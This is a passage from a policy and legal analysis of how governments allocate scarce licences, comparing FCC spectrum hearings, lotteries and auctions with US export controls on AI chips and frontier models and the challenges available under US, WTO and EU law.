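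Lotteries removed the arguments about merit but attracted a huge number of entries. The FCC received about 400,000 applications for the least valuable cellular licences, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024). If each had cost only $500 to prepare, applicants would have spent $200 million on paperwork. Many winners had no intention of running a telephone network and resold their licences, which is one reason service took more than a year, on average, to begin. According to RCR Wireless, the rules against multiple entries encouraged other abuses, including "greenmail", in which someone obstructs a rival's licence until the rival pays them to stop.

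The FCC reported these average times to complete each process:

| Method | Average time | How applicants improved their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 days | Better lawyers and engineering plans |
| Lottery | 412 days | More entries, where they could get round the rules |
| Auction | 233 days | Higher bids |

The auctions also brought in $8.0 billion between 1994 and 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which said that expected receipts far exceeded almost everyone's forecasts. By February 2001, 32 auctions had raised more than $32 billion, according to Kwerel and Strack. They also found that mobile companies that had received licences free charged customers no less than companies that had bought theirs. This is consistent with companies setting prices by what customers will pay, and it suggests that selling compute licences need not make AI services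 more expensive, provided the total licensed stays the same.

The three methods are hard to compare cleanly because the FCC used them in different decades and on licences of different kinds and values. The FCC was also reporting to Congress on its own programme. Its averages cover only the time until a licence was awarded, so they leave out the time lost to resale after a lottery. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also concluded that auctions were quicker and less costly than the earlier methods.

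GAO found the evidence on small businesses less clear. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* reports that the FCC told Congress 484 of 608 winners were "designated entities", a category that includes small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities. That count gives the winner of a rural licence the same weight as the winner of one for New York, so it doesn't show how much spectrum those firms won.

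Officials still had to make many decisions about the auction's design. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) lists several, including how to help designated firms and whether to set minimum prices. But the FCC made these decisions once, in public and before it knew who would benefit, which gives lobbyists fewer chances to influence the outcome than thousands of separate decisions would.

Congress also exempted some users from the auctions, including public safety radio and non-commercial broadcasters. An ambulance service shouldn't have to outbid a phone company. The original auction law also excluded ordinary radio and television licences, and Hazlett attributes part of the long delay in adopting auctions to regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters. That motive for choosing licensees is less reassuring, and it could apply to AI, because a government that decides which companies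 may use a model has leverage over them that it would lose by publishing a standard or holding an auction.

### The capacity of the export agency

In fiscal year 2023 BIS handled 37,943 licence applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2% of them, according to figures Reuters published in August 2025. This was far quicker than an FCC hearing, mainly because BIS judges each application separately instead of comparing rivals. But the average covers every controlled product, so it is a poor guide to how long BIS would take to review an order for 10,000 advanced chips.

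According to the same Reuters report, thousands of applications were stuck, BIS had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and an American official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Even a small loss of capacity creates a large backlog. If BIS receives 38,000 applications a year but can process only 90% of them, it ends the year with 3,800 undecided, which is more than a month's work.

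Once there is a backlog, the order in which officials review applications becomes an allocation rule. An exporter whose chief executive can call the Commerce Secretary may get an answer within weeks, while a smaller exporter with an identical application waits months, without either having to show that it is safer or more productive.

In December 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS relied too much on companies to police themselves and lacked the resources to enforce its chip controls properly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer covering Southeast Asia. Four of the five countries for which the November 2026 rule now requires licences are in that region. The rule requires BIS to judge applications individually, but with so few people to visit data centres, the agency may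 in practice favour applicants with good paperwork.

### Lobbying for chip licences

The licensing of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, shows how hard it is to tell rent seeking from ordinary diplomacy. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and Nvidia then announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, but it had received none by the end of the month. The Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department began issuing them in August, two days after Huang met Trump again. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chip sales to China.

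Krueger's account of firms making trips to the capital fits this case well. A small chip company with an equally good case could not have got two meetings with the president in a month. But the timing doesn't prove that the meetings caused the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked the sales to negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets, and a government may reasonably trade chips for something it needs. The 15% charge also sent part of the rent to the public rather than to lobbyists.

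Lobbying can give officials useful information too. Nvidia knows better than BIS how many chips it can make, and a cloud company knows which customer checks are practical. Officials could get the same facts by asking all applicants the same questions in writing, which would remove the advantage of being able to get a meeting.

Applicants spend money on whatever they think will win them a licence. If an authority publishes a security standard, a company that wants a licence hires guards and separates its networks. That spending has some value to society, so Krueger's conclusion that competition for licences wastes their whole value doesn't apply to it. If nobody knows the criteria, as outsiders complained about the trusted-partner programme, a company may reasonably decide to spend its next million dollars on a well-connected adviser.

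### What officials know that a market doesn't

Defenders of official selection have a strong reply to the evidence from shirts and telephones, which is that officials can use secret intelligence about applicants. Intelligence agencies may know, for example, that a company owner's brother-in-law buys equipment for a Chinese military laboratory, and they can tell BIS without telling anyone else. An auction shows only how much the company will pay for chips, and a published standard may miss the connection if the company has arranged its ownership to pass.

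The value of choosing licensees depends on how often officials are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are front companies, and a simple rule based on headquarters location refuses 200 applicants, of which 14 are fronts and 186 are harmless. Officials with good intelligence might catch the same number of fronts while refusing only 20 applicants, six of them harmless. With poor intelligence, they might refuse 20 applicants but catch only two fronts, turning away 18 harmless companies and licensing 18 fronts. The 2% refusal rate that BIS reported for 2023 is consistent with either case.

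The Megaspeed case gives some reason to doubt that authorities choose licensees well. If the smuggling allegations are true, Nvidia spotted the risk in its own check while the Commerce Department was, by Nvidia's account, still permitting shipments. But one disputed case can't establish an error rate, and the public rarely hears about the front companies that officials stop.

An inspector general with access to secret files could measure the error rate without exposing any sources. Reviewers new to the cases would receive a few hundred old applications, some from companies later convicted of diverting goods and others from companies whose goods inspectors have since accounted for. They would see only the information available at the time. If they identified many more of the diverters than a simple rule based on ownership and trading history did, without refusing more honest companies, the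 secret information would be worth using. The inspector general would need to publish only the totals.

BIS could test how consistent its judgements are by giving the same 200 applications to two separate teams. If the teams disagreed on 60 of them, many applicants' results would depend on which team reviewed them. BIS could also log every contact that a company's executives, lobbyists or political allies had with officials about a pending licence, then compare waiting times and approvals for similar applications with and without such contact. Finally, it could inspect a random sample of installed chips and compare the share missing among buyers it had reviewed individually with the share among those it had exempted because of their American headquarters.

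## Can selection be challenged in American law?

A company that American officials have cut off from chips or a model can argue in court that the officials had no power to restrict the product at all, or that they chose between companies in a way the law forbids. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models raised the first argument, because the Commerce Department was treating the use of a model as an export.

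### The legal basis of the June 2026 letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter. According to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on.

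Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly lets officials impose them by telling a single person that a licence is required, so a letter to one company is a permitted form of control. But Congress also told officials to identify each technology first, through a process that includes public comment. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a broad list of emerging technologies that included AI. The government could point to that notice, but asking about a whole field is much less specific than identifying a kind of model.

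The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown think the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but say BIS had never before used the provision to require a licence for every foreign person. A risk from Russian intelligence is a good reason to block Russian users, and perhaps users whose identity Anthropic can't check, but not a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and has vetted.

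Lutnick's letter of 26 June depends on the same provisions, because it only exempted listed institutions from the licence requirement. If Commerce had no power to impose that requirement, it also could not choose which institutions to exempt.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

Under the 2018 Act, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model's weights or code.

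BIS had held for years that remote use of this kind is not an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt in turn with rented computing capacity, the foreign staff of cloud companies, and software used over the internet. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and the industry had relied on them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing.

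The government's most promising reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers let a rival rebuild much of the model, giving them out starts to look like handing over the technology.

The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Sending object code abroad is an export, so the comparison helps a Canadian in Seattle more than one in Toronto. Still, a remote user of Fable 5 doesn't receive object code either. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify a limit on very heavy use much better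 than a ban on a foreign lawyer who wants a contract summarised.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology. If a model wrote a method for making a restricted military component, for instance, sending that answer abroad could be an export even though the model never left its server. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and didn't specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

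Anthropic could also have invoked the exemption for published software. The Harvard essay calls this a plausible argument, since Fable 5 was on general sale. If using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably published Fable 5; otherwise, the government had nothing to control. The argument isn't conclusive, because Anthropic sold access on its own terms and kept the weights secret. It also doesn't help with Mythos 5, which only a few partners could use.

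Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. A bill that hasn't passed is only modest evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, since legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt.

BIS avoided some of this difficulty in its November 2026 rule on rented compute by attaching the licence to the chips, which are clearly exported goods. When a model stays on an American server, BIS has no exported goods to attach a licence to. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for items it hasn't yet classified. Every developer would then know which models were covered, but BIS would still have to show that a remote user receives the item.

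### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was the first Anthropic customer to challenge the June letter in court, and the first challenger of any kind. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the directive. The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also had employees in Canada. It mainly argued that the directive went beyond what the 2018 Act allows.

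The government withdrew its controls a week later, and by 7 July Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge decided whether using a model is an export, or whether the withdrawal had made the case moot, leaving nothing for a court to resolve. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

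If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued, with some precedent, that the case was moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed as moot an appeal in a case brought by the arms maker U.S. Ordnance, after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company export licences. The government made a similar argument about files for 3D-printed guns after the State Department stopped regulating the files' export, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

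Legion would have had a good answer in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre sued over his place on the government's No Fly List. Officials then removed him and said they wouldn't relist him based on the information they had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because that promise didn't rule out relisting him for similar reasons. Lutnick's withdrawal similarly left Commerce free to send another letter about the next model. A plaintiff that drops its case this early can normally sue again.

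But a company that gets its product back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. If officials lift each restriction within a month, the courts may never rule on any of them.

### What the Export Control Reform Act leaves for the courts

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court cancel a decision that is arbitrary or rests on a wrong reading of the law. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal within the agency, but it can't ask a judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

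It can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the test is severe. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim succeeds only when an agency goes beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The D.C. Circuit had already applied a strict test under the 2018 Act in 2022, when Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the Act didn't allow BIS to blacklist it over alleged forced labour. The court thought the company unlikely to succeed because any mistake by BIS wasn't obvious enough.

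A company could therefore have the better reading of "release" and still lose. A judge who found the company's argument somewhat more convincing would rule for it under ordinary review, but would probably rule for Commerce under the stricter test, because the government's reading would be wrong but not plainly forbidden.

Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar such claims, and section 4821 does not mention them. But a German water company operating in Germany could not rely on them, because the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the American Constitution.

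A company could in theory ignore a letter and challenge it when the government prosecutes, but few executives will want to try because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

An organisation that a developer leaves off its list at the government's request faces a different obstacle. The Constitution restrains the government, so OpenAI or Anthropic can generally refuse a customer without violating it. The organisation would have to prove that officials coerced the developer or effectively made the choice themselves. If Bloomberg was right that officials approved GPT-5.6's users one by one, an excluded company would have a reasonable case, but a court would need documents that neither the government nor OpenAI has published. Lutnick's annex is much easier to attribute to the government, because he signed the letter it came with.

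### Favouring established users

A newcomer shut out by a prior-use preference might claim that the rule denies it equal treatment. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar claim in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). New Orleans had banned food carts from the French Quarter but exempted vendors who had worked there continuously for at least eight years. The two businesses that qualified had both been there for more than 20 years. Nancy Dukes, who had run her cart for two years, had to leave.

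For an ordinary economic rule, a court asks only whether the government could rationally have thought the distinction served a legitimate purpose. The Court found that the city could reduce the number of carts gradually. The city could reasonably suppose that newer vendors depended less on their business there, and that the two older vendors had become part of the area's charm.

The justices also overruled *Morey v. Doud* (1957), which had struck down an Illinois law that exempted American Express money orders by name from a licensing requirement. An economic rule, such as a closed list, is therefore no longer suspect merely because it names a favoured company.

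The Constitution holds federal officials to the same test, so it is a weak protection against grandfathering. If BIS let data centres keep the compute they had before a fixed date, it could argue that their owners had spent money relying on that compute. That reason alone would be enough. Even updating would probably survive, although firms may waste compute to earn a larger share. A court would ask only whether a sensible official could have thought it a fair way to divide the supply.

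Congress can forbid a preference that the Constitution allows, and it once partly restricted the preference for established exporters. Section 7 of the Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports of goods in short supply at home. It required him to allocate "a portion" of the licences based on factors other than past exports, including whether the buyer's country treated American goods fairly. The section set no minimum for that portion, so a president could have given 95% of the licences to established exporters and still complied.

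The 1979 Act lapsed for the last time in 2001. Presidents then used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force until 2018, when Congress repealed most of the Act, including section 7. The Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent of section 7. Even the old rule wouldn't have applied to licences that officials restrict for national security, the reason BIS gives for most of its chip controls. The rule might have applied to a measure like the GAIN AI Act, which aimed to keep chips for American buyers.

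### Singling out one company

A company can also complain that officials treated it worse than an almost identical one. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village would connect Grace Olech's home to the water supply only if she gave it a 33-foot strip of land for access, though it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. She said the village was angry about an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her claim proceed, holding that a single person can sue if officials intentionally and without a rational reason treat her differently from others in the same position.

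The Court limited this idea in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), where a public employee said she had lost her job for arbitrary reasons. The majority said that some decisions depend on so many personal judgements that different treatment is unavoidable. For example, a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of twenty has not wronged that driver. The Court thought Olech's case was different because anyone could see how far the village had departed from a clear standard.

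Most of the majority's reasoning concerned the government's role as an employer, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat licensing. In 2010, a federal appeals court in New York allowed this kind of claim against a state regulator of medical laboratories. But the claim is weaker the more a decision resembles the officer's choice of driver.

If BIS publishes a rule that data centres with a certain security certificate get a licence, and then refuses a certified data centre, that data centre can point to every certified competitor that got one. Without a published rule, BIS could say that it had weighed many factors and that no two applicants were really alike. This gives officials an unfortunate incentive to keep their criteria secret, because secrecy makes them harder to sue on this ground.

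Anthropic would have faced this difficulty if it had sued over the June letter. It believed other public models had the capabilities that worried the government, yet only its own models went offline. The government could have replied that it knew of a way round Fable 5's safeguards and had no such report about the others. That would have been a rational reason even if the method was as narrow as Anthropic said.

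### Standards and rival applications

In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), a federal appeals court was much stricter about unexplained selection. The authority received about 90,000 applications a year for public housing and had room for about 10,000 families. Applicants said it followed no clear order and never told many of them whether they were eligible. The court held that due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, requires officials to choose by "ascertainable standards". It said that if too many applicants were equally qualified, the authority should use a fair method such as a lottery or the order of application.

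A company that wants an advanced model through the trusted-partner programme has a much weaker due process claim than a poor family that meets the conditions for public housing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim to it under existing law, and hoping to get it isn't enough. The 2018 Act gives nobody a right to export, and President Trump's June order on frontier models creates no enforceable rights.

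Due process helps existing users more than new applicants, even where no rule prefers them. The D.C. Circuit decided in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it before the president made it sell its American wind-farm projects. A data-centre operator that loses the right to use chips it has already bought could make the same argument, while one that never got the chips would have little to rely on.

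Rival applicants have sometimes done better under a particular statute. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), two companies wanted the same frequency in neighbouring parts of Michigan, where their stations would have interfered with each other. The FCC granted one application and scheduled a hearing on the other. The Supreme Court held that the FCC had to consider the two together, because the hearing was meaningless once the frequency had been assigned.

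A binding cap creates the same conflict. If BIS had approved a cloud company's order for 50,000 H100s under the Diffusion Rule, it would in effect have decided the application a national laboratory filed a week later. But *Ashbacker* protected a right to a hearing that Congress gave to radio applicants and not to export applicants, so allocating chips first come, first served is probably lawful, even if it works badly.

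An authority that did have to hold hearings could avoid most of them by publishing a standard. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Supreme Court let the FCC reject applicants without a full hearing for each if they already owned more than a set number of stations. BIS could similarly set out the security it expects in a single rule.

### Punishing a critic

Officials may not use a licence to punish a company for what it has said, even when they could have refused the licence for another reason. Two courts applied this principle in 2026 to the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk and reached opposite results.

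Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended that position. In late February and early March the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court.

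Anthropic won in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the test Judge Rita Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then loses unless it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway.

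The record showed that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised its work and gave it high security clearances. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute had become public, and they acted the day after Amodei published a statement. The Pentagon wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

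A month later Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it rejected a contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. They also found that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly by telling it the reasons promptly and then letting it respond. Lin had decided that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

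Differences between the statutes explain part of this. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Washington majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat", as reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

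The statutes don't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent, but they are a little easier to reconcile given what each court reviewed. The D.C. Circuit reviewed something close to a customer's decision to stop buying from a supplier, which would naturally follow a failure to agree terms. Lin was also reviewing an order that, on its face, stopped defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated work, and a failed negotiation explains that much less well.

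Lin made a similar distinction when she chose her legal test. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates other people's business. She decided that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond a customer's choice of supplier. On this reasoning, a decision about which private companies may use Mythos 5 should face the stricter test, because the government is regulating their dealings with Anthropic rather than buying anything itself.

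Such a claim is also one of the few that section 4821 leaves open. A hospital group removed from a list of approved users after criticising the White House could sue even if the model was lawfully under export control. But it would have to prove why officials removed it, and they usually won't state their reasons publicly. Timing alone would be weak evidence if twenty other organisations were removed on the same day.

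On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

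### Charging for a licence

American law restricts selling export licences more than it restricts choosing who gets them. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), nobody may charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. BIS could hardly auction licences without violating this ban. Section 7 of the 1979 Act allowed licence fees for goods in short supply, but Congress has since repealed that section.

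The Constitution adds a ban that Congress can't repeal by passing a law: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court reads it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), exporters challenged a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The government called it a fee for using the ports. The Court unanimously disagreed, because a fee has to reflect the service that the exporter receives, and the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour.

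The 25% charge on chips bound for China is 200 times the rate of the harbour charge. On a $25,000 chip, the 25% charge is $6,250, while the harbour charge would have been about $31. No plausible cost of reviewing a licence rises in proportion to the price of the chip.

In January 2026, however, Trump imposed the charge as a tariff on imports rather than a charge on exports, using a 1962 law that allows tariffs for national security. The importer pays it when the chips arrive from Taiwan, because they have to enter the United States for BIS's independent tests before they go to China.

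This takes the form of an ordinary import duty, which the Constitution allows. It also falls outside the wording of the ban on licence fees, because customs officers collect the money and no one pays BIS to consider an application. The government can also argue that a chip made in Taiwan and tested in America is not obviously an article "exported from any State".

But Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses. If two identical H200s arrived on the same aircraft, one staying in Texas and the other going on to Shanghai, the importer would owe the tariff only on the second. Importers also normally get a duty back when they re-export goods, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund. In effect, the tariff looks very much like a tax on exports. The courts might still accept it, since they have not settled whether an import duty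 becomes an export tax when it applies only to re-exported goods.

The 15% charge that Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to pay on their licensed chip sales to China is harder to defend, because it was a direct share of export revenue. The companies' consent makes it look more like a contract, but if consent were enough, the government could easily avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes by banning an export and then selling exemptions.

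The obvious plaintiffs against either charge are the companies that pay it. Nvidia could sue for a refund of the tariff, but it would be suing the government that must approve its next shipment. A competitor or an ordinary taxpayer would struggle to show that the charge had harmed them enough to bring a case.

An auction of export licences would face the same constitutional objection even if Congress removed the ban on fees. The government could argue that a winning bid is the price of a valuable permission and not a tax, but the permission is valuable only because the government restricted the export. Congress could, however, sell permits to run chips in American data centres, much as it sells radio frequencies, because a company that uses its chips at home isn't exporting them.

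## Trade law and European law on quotas and favoured users

A Malaysian data centre that can't get a licence from BIS has few rights in an American court. Malaysia has more options, because it and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to limit their restrictions on trade with one another. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the data centre would have to persuade the Malaysian government to complain. If Malaysia won, the WTO would normally just recommend that the United States change its rule, with no compensation for the company.

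### Export quotas and equal treatment between countries

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, bans almost all limits on the quantity of exports to other members, whether imposed by quota, licence or other means, but allows export duties. The Diffusion Rule's country caps would have broken this article unless an exception applied. A licence requirement that sets no quantity can also break it, because officials may refuse a licence.

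Informal government pressure on companies can count as a restriction under trade law. In 1988 a GATT panel examined how Japan discouraged its companies from exporting semiconductors below cost. The government had not banned these sales, but it monitored the companies' prices and urged them not to sell below cost. The panel treated this as a restriction because the companies had strong reasons to comply and the system depended on the government. By the same reasoning, a "voluntary" request from the US government to keep a product from foreign buyers could count as a government measure, even if an American court would want proof of coercion.

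WTO rules let governments limit exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product. In *China – Raw Materials* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body found that this exception didn't cover a quota on a type of bauxite that China had kept in place for about a decade. The January 2026 chip rule, which puts American customers ahead of Chinese ones, looks a little like a shortage measure, but it has no end date, and a wait for chips at an American data centre is probably not a critical shortage.

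If an exception allows a limit, Article XIII governs how a country may apply it. The WTO's *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions* gives the text and its history. A member may not restrict exports to one country unless it similarly restricts exports of the same product to all others. For import quotas, members must also aim to give each supplying country the share it would have had without the quota. If the main suppliers can't agree on shares, the default is to base them on trade in "a previous representative period". These principles also cover export restrictions, as far as they can apply.

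The GATT therefore starts by favouring countries that have traded in the past, but panels have made adjustments for those whose trade is growing. They normally base quota shares on trade in the previous three years. In a 1980 dispute over Chilean apples, the panel replaced one of those years because restrictions had distorted trade, and held that the European Community should have allowed for Chile's growing capacity to export. In 1984 another panel faulted the United States for cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota from 58,000 short tons to 6,000 for reasons unrelated to the sugar trade.

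The Diffusion Rule would have been hard to defend under Article XIII. The closest allies had no country cap, while Poland and Malta had the same cap. It allowed about one H100 for every 740 people in Poland and every 11 in Malta, a very different distribution from what the two countries would have bought in an open market.

However, Article XIII addresses discrimination between countries, not between companies. If BIS gave a country its fair share but let one cloud company have all of it, the article would do little to help that company's rivals. In 1950 GATT members adopted a code asking officials who favour established importers to consider "qualified and financially responsible newcomers", but described it as guidance, not an obligation.

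### Goods, services and files

Chips are goods, so the GATT applies to them. Refusing to ship them to a Thai data centre restricts trade in goods, even if the refusal is based on who will rent them.

Renting out computing time is a service, and answering questions through an API most likely is too. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no general ban on limiting exports of services. It mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell services, so it does little for a Chinese company that wants to buy computing time from an American one. A Chinese cloud company that rents American chips to serve its own customers could argue that it is a supplier as well as a buyer, but it would have a weaker case under the GATS than a buyer of chips has under Article XI of the GATT.

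Model weights are harder to classify. A disk containing them is a good, but WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a file sent over the internet is a good or a service. A government that blocks the export of weights may therefore need an exception only if they count as goods.

### Licences for established traders

A measure can also fall under both treaties. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled this in *EC – Bananas III* (1997), also the leading case on reserving licences for established companies. The European Community capped the quantity of bananas, mostly Latin American, that could be imported at a low tariff, and divided the import licences according to companies' past trade. It gave 66.5% to companies that had imported these bananas, 30% to companies that had traded bananas from Europe and its former colonies, and 3.5% to newcomers.

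The second group received 30% of the licences for a trade in which many of its members had no record. A company that had always imported from Ecuador might have to buy a licence from one of them, and so pay that competitor the scarcity rent. The Appellate Body upheld findings that this reserved share discriminated against foreign wholesalers and encouraged companies to buy the favoured fruit. The problem was the kind of past trade the Community had chosen to reward, and the Appellate Body did not hold that counting past trade is always wrong.

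The Community then tried a simpler division, giving 92% to established importers and 8% to newcomers, based on imports between 1994 and 1996. In 1999 a panel rejected that too, because those figures came from years when the old system was in force and so carried its discrimination forward. A compute authority that based shares on chip deliveries in 2025 would have a similar problem, since American restrictions had already determined who could buy.

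China's export quotas raised the issue more directly, because China gave them only to companies that had exported before and had enough capital. But the main legal argument against these conditions relied on China's promises, made when it joined the WTO in 2001, to let every enterprise in the country trade and to stop requiring trading experience.

In *China – Raw Materials*, a panel found in 2011 that the conditions broke these promises. The Appellate Body then declared the findings on quota allocation moot and of no legal effect, according to a Chinese statement reported by Third World Network. It had decided that the complaints by the United States, the EU and Mexico did not make clear which measures broke which rules, so the case did not settle the question of past exports.

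A more general finding was lost at the same time. The panel had found that China breached the GATT's requirement that every member administer its trade rules reasonably and impartially, because officials could refuse a quota to a company that lacked "operation capacity", a term China hadn't defined. If the finding had stood, it would have helped a government complaining that BIS reviews data centres case by case without publishing its criteria.

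The argument about past exports succeeded in the WTO panel report *China – Rare Earths* (2014). The panel found that China had broken its accession promises by requiring exporters of rare earths and molybdenum to have exported before and to hold a minimum amount of capital. The panel let China argue that conservation justified these conditions, because the promise on trading rights was subject to China's right to regulate trade, as the ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* explains, but China failed to show that the conditions helped conservation. The panel rejected the EU's separate claim that the molybdenum condition discriminated against foreign companies, according to Third World Network.

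The United States and other governments argued against China's conditions, but the United States has never made the promises that China made. If BIS gave chip licences only to companies with a record of exporting, *China – Rare Earths* would therefore be embarrassing for the United States but a weak precedent against it.

For imports, the WTO's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures* is a compromise that binds all members. Under Article 3.5(j), officials should consider an applicant's past imports, including whether it fully used its earlier licences. If it did not, they must examine the reasons. They must also consider giving newcomers a reasonable share, though the agreement sets no percentage, and should keep licences large enough to be economic. Other clauses give qualified companies an equal right to apply, and rejected applicants a right to reasons and an appeal.

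These rules do not cover American export licences, but they could cover Beijing's approvals for importing H200s, since the agreement applies whenever a company must apply to officials before it can import. A Chinese start-up turned away in favour of Alibaba would then be entitled to ask why. But Washington would have to bring the complaint, and it is unlikely to challenge China for limiting purchases of American chips.

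### What counts as security

Under Article XXI of the GATT, a member may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall into one of a few categories, two of which are relevant here: trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar exception.

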